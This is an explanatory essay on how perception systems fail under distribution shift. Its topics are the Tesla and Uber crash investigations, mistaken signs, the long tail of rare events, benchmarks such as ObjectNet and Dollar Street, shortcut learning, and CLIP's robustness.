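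The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the two drivers. The truck driver failed to give way, and the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on Autopilot. The NTSB also found that Tesla's design contributed, because Autopilot allowed long periods of inattention and worked on roads for which the owner's manual did not recommend it. The system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot.

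Mobileye announced that, from 2018, its systems would detect vehicles turning across a car's path. In March 2019, another partly automated Tesla collided with a truck and trailer at an intersection in Delray Beach, Florida, and one person died, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

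On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and from a goal that came with its label. A vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still.

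Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history. Without it, the software could not calculate a speed, which requires at least two positions:

speed = (position now − earlier position) / time between them

A person who moves 1.4 metres towards the car's lane in one second is approaching it at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. Calculating that speed requires an earlier position to subtract from the latest one. The car's records show how often it had only the latest position.

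| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
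| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A consistent label would not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some history of her movement, but it still expected her to move along the road because vehicles and bicycles usually do. The correct label would have helped only partly, because the software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk and made no allowance for jaywalking. Away from a crosswalk, it could predict that someone would cross only from their movement, and only while it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

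The planning software then made matters worse. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds only very hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before such braking because it worried about false alarms. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the software was set to slow only gradually in such cases. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to stop the two radar systems from interfering with each other. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

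Recognition, prediction and planning all failed in Tempe, but it is less clear how far distribution shift was to blame. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and such people may have been scarce in the training data, but the *Vehicle Automation Report* does not describe those data. Uber knew about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally seen people cross away from crosswalks and were trained for it, but the software had no rule for jaywalking.

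After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for jaywalking, and brake without the delay. When Uber ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash, it identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash that its engineers had already studied. The later version also included other changes, so the result does not show which changes mattered.

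### Objects that are not on the list

Uber's short list of labels was typical of the time. In *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), who worked at Uber and the University of Toronto, point out that engineers usually train such systems to find only a few known classes, a small fraction of what a robot may meet. Their main dataset labelled each lidar point as vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike or road, and left everything else unlabelled. They later marked 10,127 individual objects outside these classes in the 1,000 scenes of its test set.

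When a system with a closed list of classes meets a horse on the road, an example Wong and colleagues use, it can give the horse a wrong label, treat it as background or call it unknown. They built a network that first assigns lidar points to the known classes where they fit. It then groups the remaining points into separate unknown objects, using the points' positions and learned features that are similar for points on the same object. The score combined how many objects the network found with how exactly it outlined them. On a set of unusual scenes, the network scored 62.5 out of 100 for unknown objects, against 57.9 for the best alternative. On ordinary scenes, it scored 66.0 for unknown objects and 81.5 for known ones.

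A car that detects an unknown object still has to decide how to treat it. In Tempe, Uber's car detected one, labelled it "other" and assumed that it would not move. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* gives the example of an object lying on the road that might be an empty plastic bag, which the car can safely drive over, or a heavy package, which it can't. It also mentions a person carrying a large box, whom the software might not recognize as a person. Later researchers worked on alarm scores that signal when a system's input is unfamiliar.

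### Cyclists on a van and a stop sign on a billboard

A system can also fail by detecting an object from its list of categories that isn't really there. In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* showed a van with a picture of cyclists on its back, which image-recognition software had detected as real cyclists. Cognata, a company that builds driving simulators, had found the example. The failure was only in software that analysed camera images, and the article does not report that any car braked or swerved.

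In April 2021, Tesla owner Andy Weedman reported that his car kept braking on the same stretch of road, and that it took him a few drives to notice the cause, a stop sign printed on a billboard. His video shows the car, with Autopilot on, slowing from 35 mph to a complete stop, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses, and next to the sign it showed a police officer who would have been about 20 feet tall, as Jalopnik notes. Weedman's account is convincing because the braking happened repeatedly at one place, though only Tesla's data could confirm the cause.

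The picture on the billboard did look like a stop sign, so in one sense the software identified it correctly. Its mistake was treating the sign as if it governed the road the car was on. A driver judges whether a sign applies from several clues that may lie outside the sign's outline.

Size is one clue, but a single camera image can't measure it without knowing the distance. The width of an object in the image is proportional to

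real width / distance

Suppose a real stop sign is 0.75 metres wide and 30 metres away, while one printed on a billboard is 2.25 metres wide and 90 metres away. The ratio of width to distance is 0.025 for both, so they look equally large. After the car drives 10 metres, the real sign looks 50% wider (0.75/20 = 0.0375), but the printed one looks only 12.5% wider (2.25/80 = 0.028). A system can therefore tell them apart by comparing successive frames or by measuring the distance with lidar.

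Position and mounting also help distinguish real objects from pictures. A real stop sign usually stands on its own post near where cars must stop, whereas the printed sign was part of a much larger panel. The cyclists pictured on the van were on a flat surface and moved exactly as the van did. A map can show that there is no junction or permanent stop sign at that point, but maps also omit temporary signs, so a car cannot safely ignore every unmapped sign.

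Even a real, correctly mounted sign may not apply to the lane a car is in. Fraunhofer describes a 50 mph sign between a motorway and its exit lane. Drivers understand that the limit is only for cars leaving the motorway. A car that reads the sign correctly must still link it to the right lane, as it must with traffic lights at a junction with several lanes.

Jalopnik points out that a car retrained to ignore signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign standing in front of one. To reduce both errors, the system has to use the sign's surroundings, which it won't learn to do from more pictures of stop signs alone. People can also deliberately alter signs to mislead driving systems. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested how well newer systems read unusual signs.

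### How many miles it takes to meet a rare event

Weedman called his billboard an "edge case", the industry's term for an unusual situation at the limits of what a system can handle. It is easy to underestimate how much driving it takes to find them all. Suppose an event occurs on average once every N miles, at random. The chance of meeting it at least once in M miles is

1 − exp(−M/N)

If an event happens on average once every million miles, a fleet has a 63% chance of encountering it in one million miles of driving and a 95% chance in three million. Training and testing need more than one example, and collecting 100 would take about 100 million miles. As of 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to the statistician Susan Paddock, quoted by GlobalSpec. A developer with that mileage would have had a 27% chance of never encountering the event,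 and would have needed about 77 times as much driving to collect 100 examples.

The long tail makes this worse because some kinds of rare event are much rarer than others. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 kinds each occur once per million miles, 10,000 each occur once per 10 million, and 100,000 each occur once per 100 million. Each group then produces one event per 1,000 miles, so a new fleet at first encounters a new kind about every 330 miles. After 10 million miles, it has encountered practically all of the first group, but only 63% of the second and 10% of the third, and it still encounters a new kind about every 790 miles. After 100 million miles, the figure is about 2,700 miles. Whenever rarer events come in more varieties, new kinds keep appearing long after the common ones have become familiar.

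Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. In its 2016 statement, Tesla said the Florida death was the first known in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one death per 94 million miles for all US vehicles. At the national rate, 130 million miles would produce an average of 1.4 deaths, with a 60% chance of one or none, so the record could easily have been luck. The national figure also covers every kind of road, while Tesla's manual recommended Autopilot for highways. A fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles (3 × 94 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its system is no deadlier than the average.

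In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock estimated that proving autonomous vehicles safe could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock argued that developers would need new ways of testing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a safety mailing list, a researcher objected that developers do not start from zero, because they take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and safe miles add to the confidence they already have. But the researcher accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

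### More sensors, more miles, simulation and maps

The industry responded to problems like the picture of cyclists on the van by combining different sensors. Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, told MIT Technology Review that each type makes up for weaknesses in the others. Lidar can detect that a picture is flat, for example, but it can't tell a red traffic light from a green one.

How the software combines the sensors also matters. Suppose that two sensors each detect 90% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it responds to 99% of obstacles but also brakes in about 2% of harmless scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it brakes in just 0.01% of harmless scenes but responds to only 81% of obstacles. Tesla's system in Florida required both sensors to report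 an obstacle. Uber's car in Tempe had more types of sensor and detected the pedestrian in time, so another sensor would have helped only if it had improved how the software labeled the pedestrian.

In its 2016 statement, Tesla predicted that the risk of injury would keep falling as miles accumulated and the software accounted for "increasingly rare events". A large fleet of customers' cars can collect miles far faster than a few test cars, but somebody still has to notice the rare event and work out what went wrong, as Weedman did with the billboard.

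Simulation avoids the wait, because once engineers know about a situation, they can repeat it thousands of times, with different lighting or speeds, without endangering anyone. Kalra and Paddock recommended virtual testing and tests of chosen scenarios. Simulation is weaker at revealing situations that nobody has thought of. A system can also learn shortcuts from artificial images, as did the detector that learned the single roadside texture in a game engine.

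The fourth answer was to limit where the car drives and map that area in detail. Fraunhofer describes a version where the map records which signs and lights apply to which lane, and the city tells the operator about roadworks in advance. If the car meets an unknown object, a person elsewhere looks at the camera image and tells the car what to do. This approach makes it much easier to judge which signs and lights apply to the car, but it depends on the map being current and on people behaving as the software's designers assumed. Uber's test car was also restricted to mapped routes, and its software was designed on the assumption that pedestrians would cross at the crosswalks.

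## 2018 to 2021: Tests that remove the usual background, viewpoint and country

The scene classifier that misread lived-in kitchens faced several changes at once, so researchers could not tell from its score which change caused the most errors. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers built test sets that change one usual feature of the training photographs, such as the background, viewpoint or country, and keep as much else as possible the same. The networks they tested date from 2012 to 2019, and the scores are now out of date, since newer models do much better on ObjectNet, the most ambitious of these tests.

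### The same animals in front of other cameras

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer frames the animal, and the background hardly changes from one picture to the next. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used such pictures to test whether a network that recognizes animals in one place also recognizes them in another. Their dataset had 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Because the sites were all in one region, their species and vegetation were much the same. They trained a classifier on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites.

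The classifier's error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so label shift probably doesn't explain the difference. In a version of the test with images cropped to the animal, doubling the number of training images per site raised accuracy at new sites only from 83.0% to 83.4%. Beery and colleagues estimate that a classifier needs 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at a new site as it does with 500 at a familiar one.

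Learned scenery can't fully explain why the classifier did worse at new sites. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rate still more than doubled, from 8% at familiar sites to 20% at new ones. The surroundings made recognition harder at both. The crops still contained some background, and the sites also differed in camera type, lighting and angle.

Detecting animals worked better at new sites than identifying them. A detector's average precision fell from about 77 to 71 at new sites, and by less than one point when the researchers used the most confident detection from each short burst of frames. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a remedy based on this difference, in which a general detector finds the animals and a classifier trained on a small set of labelled local pictures then identifies them. Like most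 of the remedies described earlier, this one needs pictures from the place where it will be used.

### ImageNet rebuilt by its own recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set in the same way as the original. ImageNet's makers had collected pictures from Flickr and paid workers to confirm that each one showed the right object. Recht and colleagues took Flickr pictures uploaded in a similar period and gave workers the same instructions. Their test set had 10,000 images, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Random variation should have moved the networks' scores by about one point, but the scores fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best network dropped from 83% to 72%.

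One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the old test images. In that case the newest networks, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the others:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

By this formula, a network that scored 60% on the old test would lose 13.6 points, and one that scored 80% would lose 11.4. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were simply a little harder.

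The researchers measured this by selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image out of a grid as an example of its class. They drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures, using a different rule for each.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
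| Take any picture that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the pictures that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the rule for selecting pictures moved accuracy by 14 points, although every label was right. Dataset makers who keep only the pictures that everyone agrees on will therefore overstate a network's accuracy.

The pictures in the first row matched the originals in selection frequency, yet the networks did much worse on them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Only about ten workers had rated each picture, so a picture could score high by chance. In a hypothetical case, if 90% of workers would select a clear picture and 60% an ambiguous one, the chance of getting exactly nine votes out of ten is 39% for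 a clear picture and 4% for an ambiguous one. If 10% of ImageNet's pictures are ambiguous, only about 1% of its nine-vote pictures are. If 70% of the raw Flickr pictures are ambiguous, about 20% of their nine-vote pictures are. Two sets can therefore have the same scores even though one is harder.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The rebuilt test is therefore weak evidence that networks fail on new pictures of equal difficulty, and better evidence that they lose several points when the pictures become slightly less clear.

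### Soap, spices and refrigerators in 264 homes

The rebuilt test set still consisted of photographs that people had posted to Flickr. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested recognition of the same categories of object in different homes. They used Dollar Street, a collection for which photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and photographed the same list of household items in each. It also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

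DeVries and colleagues ran 20,455 of these photographs, in 117 classes, through a network trained on public data and the recognition services sold by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai in February 2019. People judged whether any of a system's first five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those above $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Accuracy was 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Because income and country are hard to separate, the researchers repeated the analysis on 2,221 photographs from India alone and found that accuracy still rose with income.

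Dollar Street's labels are open to objection because they sometimes name a thing by its use. A "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps food cool, and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it has identified the object correctly. DeVries and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) later relabelled the collection to record both the function and the usual name, such as "straw mat" for one of the beds. Matching labels by computer can add more errors. The list in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) pairs Dollar Street's "bed" with ImageNet's "day bed", and "toys" with "toyshop". The 2019 study avoided that problem by using human judges, though all of them lived in the United States.

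Some of the income gap therefore comes from the labels, and DeVries and colleagues did not recalculate the gap without the doubtful classes. Other mistakes clearly came from the systems themselves. All six mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food, including cheese and bread. Toothbrushes were harder to recognize in homes without a bathroom.

Web searches help to explain why. The makers of ImageNet and two other large collections searched mainly in English, and few of the collections' Flickr pictures with known locations came from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" in English and in Hindi, the results looked quite different.

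### ObjectNet assigns the room, the rotation and the viewpoint

Dollar Street's homes differ in many ways at once, and nobody controlled how the photographers held the camera. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to combine the variety of real homes with the control of a laboratory. They paid people on Mechanical Turk to photograph their own belongings and randomly assigned conditions such as background and viewpoint. The test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object.

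A worker chose an object from a short list, and a phone app assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. The app showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The worker moved the object to the room, turned it to match, and lined it up with an outline of the box on the screen. Workers almost never saw an example of the object, because that might have influenced which teapot or chair they picked.

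Random assignment in ObjectNet breaks the link between an object and its usual setting and orientation. In web photographs, a plate is usually the right way up and in a kitchen or on a table, so a network can use these cues to guess "plate", but they are of little help in ObjectNet. Barbu and colleagues also released no training images, prohibited training on the test images, and put a thin red border around each one so that others could spot it in a training set.

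The researchers began with 420 common objects and dropped those that were rare, unsafe, private, confusing or hard to move. Beds were too hard to move, so ObjectNet can't be used to test networks on made and unmade beds. It also isn't a sample of ordinary homes, because it shows objects in unusual positions and rooms, such as a teapot on its side in a bedroom. An ObjectNet score therefore measures how much a network depends on the usual arrangement of objects, but doesn't estimate how often it would fail in an ordinary home.

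### People stage photographs even when told not to

Almost 6,000 workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the researchers discarded about 48% of them. In 23% of cases, the worker had photographed a screen, often for lack of the real object. Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds, and 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information. Some photographs had more than one of these problems. Models classified the pictures of screens very easily, as one would expect if the workers had displayed typical images of the objects.

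According to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models*, some workers also put their objects on white backgrounds, added labels or otherwise tried to make the photographs look better. They hadn't been asked to do this and were apparently trying to help.

Some of the photographs submitted for ObjectNet were staged, even though none had passed through social media, a search engine or tagging. At least part of the bias therefore arises when a person takes a picture to show somebody an object, and collecting pictures without the web will not remove it. To counter it, Barbu and colleagues needed detailed instructions and a manual check of every photograph.

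The evidence is limited, because neither account gives the number of workers who did this. The workers also had different motives from people who tidy a bedroom before posting a photo of it. They were paid and knew that somebody would check their pictures, so they may have thought a clean background was more likely to be accepted.

### A fall of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six well-known networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 object classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet. MIT News reports a drop from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%, which must refer to top-5 accuracy. Better networks scored higher on both collections, but the gap did not close. Seven people who listed the objects in ObjectNet scenes answered correctly about 95% of the time.

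To see which habit mattered most, the researchers compared the best and worst conditions for each class. On average, the gap was about 15 points between rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. Using only the better conditions restored most of the network's ImageNet accuracy, so they concluded that the controls explain the fall in accuracy.

These gaps are probably too large, because sorting the conditions from best to worst counts random variation as part of the gap. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. At the network's 29% accuracy, chance alone would separate a class's best and worst rooms by more than 10 points. Choosing the best conditions after seeing the results has the same flaw. The random assignment was sound, but this analysis doesn't reliably show how much room, rotation and viewpoint each contributed to the errors.

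Barbu and colleagues also made one exception to their ban on training, retraining the last layer of one network on some ObjectNet pictures and testing it on others. Top-1 accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. On eleven other collections, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. The network evidently could not fix the problem by learning some simple quirk of the new photographs. But only its last layer was retrained, so retraining the whole network might have helped more.

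### How much of the fall survives a second look

An ImageNet picture usually shows one object, while an ObjectNet picture often shows several and has a label for only one. A network that correctly names the table under a labelled teapot is therefore marked wrong. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs of classes shared with ImageNet, and gave the networks only the part of each photograph inside the box.

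With cropping, accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the published scores, which reduces the original gap to roughly 30 points. In a comparison using only Borji's code, cropping added 20 to 30 points, but from a lower starting point. Accuracy for bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Even on the most generous assumptions, Borji found a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested newer networks using an early release of Borji's boxes and also found a solid improvement from cropping.

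The cropped score is the fairer measure of whether a network recognizes an object from an odd angle, but the full-picture test is closer to what a household robot would face, because the robot's images wouldn't already be cropped to the object.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) pointed out that ObjectNet's objects are mostly in the middle of tall, narrow phone pictures, so a network can score higher just by zooming in on the centre. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network copes better with unusual positions.

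Borji also found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hands holding them, and many pictures that people could identify only after a careful look. He gives examples but no count. The 95% human score came from people listing the objects in a whole scene, which is a different task from naming one cropped object. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, who include several of ObjectNet's makers, proposed a better measure of difficulty, the shortest time a picture must be flashed on a screen for people to recognize the object. In tests of this kind with cropped pictures and 50 possible answers, the range of difficulty in ObjectNet was not very different from that in ImageNet, so hard pictures probably don't account for all of the gap left after cropping.

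*OOWL500* provides separate evidence that viewpoint matters. Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021) used drones to take 120,000 pictures of 500 objects in a laboratory. They found considerable bias in ImageNet towards certain poses and professional-looking photographs, and adding the drone pictures to the training data reduced this bias.

### Shortcuts as the proposed mechanism

The usual explanation for these results is that the networks had learned shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had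 learned position rather than shape.

At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Only a test that breaks the link between a cue and the label can distinguish these rules, as ObjectNet breaks the link between rooms and plates. The false giraffes in people's homes are also consistent with reliance on a cue, in this case blotches.

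People can't always see the shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token in the picture, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. They argue that even very large datasets contain many such cues. A network's design also affects which shortcuts it can take. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have taken the shortcut with the stars.

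### Cutting objects out and changing what is behind them

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) directly tested how backgrounds affect image recognition. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects with software and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set, each background came from another picture of the same class, so an insect might appear on a different leaf. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. Both sets contain the same objects and the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy must come from the backgrounds.

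Networks trained on the full ImageNet were 6 to 14 points less accurate with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the same class. One common network, ResNet-50, scored 96.2% on the untouched pictures, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Cutting and pasting therefore lowered its accuracy by about 14 points, and the misleading backgrounds lowered it by another 6. Without the same-class set, the whole 20-point drop would have seemed to come from the background. When the researchers trained the same design on only the nine classes, the gap between the same-class and random sets grew from 6 to 14 points, which they could not explain.

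Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, chose the right class 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, which suggests that progress on ImageNet did not come only from making better use of backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that recognition declines steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object.

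A loss of 6 to 14 points is much smaller than the original drop on ObjectNet. The two figures are not strictly comparable, though, because telling a dog from a vehicle is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Background is at most one of several shortcuts, and the experiment did not test the effects of rotation or viewpoint.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues also tried training a network on objects with random backgrounds as a remedy. Its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on such pictures but fell on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue. The method also requires knowing which cue to scramble and being able to change it. Software can move an insect to another leaf, but producing the back of a chair from a photograph of the front is much harder.

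## 2021 to 2026: Training on hundreds of millions of captioned web images

Scrambling backgrounds removes only one shortcut at a time. Another approach is to train on so many kinds of pictures that few new ones are unfamiliar. Starting in 2021 with CLIP, a network made by OpenAI, this approach produced much larger gains on the shifted tests than any earlier technique.

### Learning from captions

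Web pages pair pictures with text, so nobody has to check each picture against a list of categories, as paid workers did for ImageNet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million such pairs and trained CLIP to match each picture to its caption. They searched for text containing any of about 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each so that the most popular subjects would not dominate the dataset.

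CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. The similarity s_ij between image i and text j is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. At each training step, CLIP takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every caption. The probability it gives to caption j for image i is

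exp(c · s_ij) / (exp(c · s_i1) + … + exp(c · s_iN))

where c is a multiplier that training also adjusts. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged with the same calculation in the other direction, where CLIP has to pick the right image for each caption. Reducing this loss moves matching embeddings together and mismatched ones apart, so researchers call the method contrastive training.

The trained network can classify pictures zero-shot, without any labelled examples of the task. The user writes each category as a caption, such as "a photo of a kitchen", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. Suppose a picture's similarities to captions for kitchen, laboratory and bedroom are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and c is 20. Multiplying by c gives 6, 5 and 4, and softmax turns these into 67%, 24% and 9%, the same probabilities as in the ordinary classifier example at the start. The user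 can add a category just by writing another caption. Like an ordinary classifier, though, CLIP still assigns one of the given categories to an object that none of the captions describes.

### Accuracy beyond what the standard test predicts

Better networks tend to score higher on every test, shifted or not, which makes it hard to tell whether a new method has dealt with the shift itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test but loses nearly three times as much. They therefore defined effective robustness:

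effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary networks trained on ImageNet. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the formula that Recht and colleagues found is a good approximation. A network with 76.2% on the original test should score

1.11 × 76.2% − 20.2% = 64.4%

on the rebuilt one. If it scores 64.4%, its effective robustness is zero, however good its accuracy. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is 5.6 points.

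Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks this way, including 86 that used a technique meant to make them robust. Most of the techniques gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, which arise from unmodified photographs. Many had been developed on artificial distortions such as added noise, and success on those was at best weakly related to success on new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. Averaged over the tests of newly collected pictures, the best gains were around two points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

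CLIP's gains were much larger. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that introduced the network, compares it with ResNet-101, which was trained on ImageNet and has the same accuracy on that dataset.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet rebuilt by Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
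| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 2.7% | 77.1% |

On the rebuilt ImageNet, ResNet-101 is almost exactly on the line and CLIP is 5.7 points above it. On ObjectNet, which includes pictures of objects such as teapots lying on their sides in bedrooms, CLIP got more than twice as many pictures right as ResNet-101. The bottom row exaggerates the difference between the models, because that test includes only photographs that a close relative of ResNet-101 had got wrong. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because several of the tests have far fewer categories than ImageNet's 1,000. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift.

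Part of this advantage comes from using ImageNet as the standard test. ResNet-101 had trained on ImageNet and could benefit from its quirks, while ImageNet was a new collection for CLIP. When Radford and colleagues fitted the last stage of CLIP to ImageNet's training images, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points but its average accuracy on the shifted tests did not rise, so the gain evidently came from knowledge specific to ImageNet. Even allowing for this effect, CLIP's real gain is large, because earlier networks had come nowhere near 72% on ObjectNet, however much they specialised in ImageNet.

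*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than comparable ImageNet networks to natural distribution shifts, but generally not on its other tests.

### Captions, quantity or choice of pictures

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. It was trained on more images, selected differently, and with a new loss. It also used language in both training and testing, where the categories were written as text. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

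The quantity of training data was the easiest explanation to rule out. Taori and others had already shown that training on a random part of a collection lowers a network's accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test sets, but along the same trend line, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images that had both labels and captions. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, and the team recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. A picture labelled "drake", for example, had the title "Reflected Duck". They then trained some networks on the captions by CLIP's method and others on the labels in the usual way. Both kinds ended up roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet networks, so the captions had added no effective robustness. The caption-trained networks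 were weak, reaching at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 9.1% on ObjectNet, and the comparison assumes that the line means the same thing at such low accuracy as at 76%.

Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a varied set of web pictures and removing nearly all the language. They took 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, a collection of Flickr uploads, and trained a network on the images alone. Then they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories, used any match as a label and discarded the text. A caption about the ruins of an abbey church became "church". This crude procedure did about as well as CLIP's own method on the same pictures. Only changing the training pictures produced large gains in effective robustness. The loss and the written categories contributed little or nothing. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained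 on any of six web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet's pictures with their Flickr captions were not.

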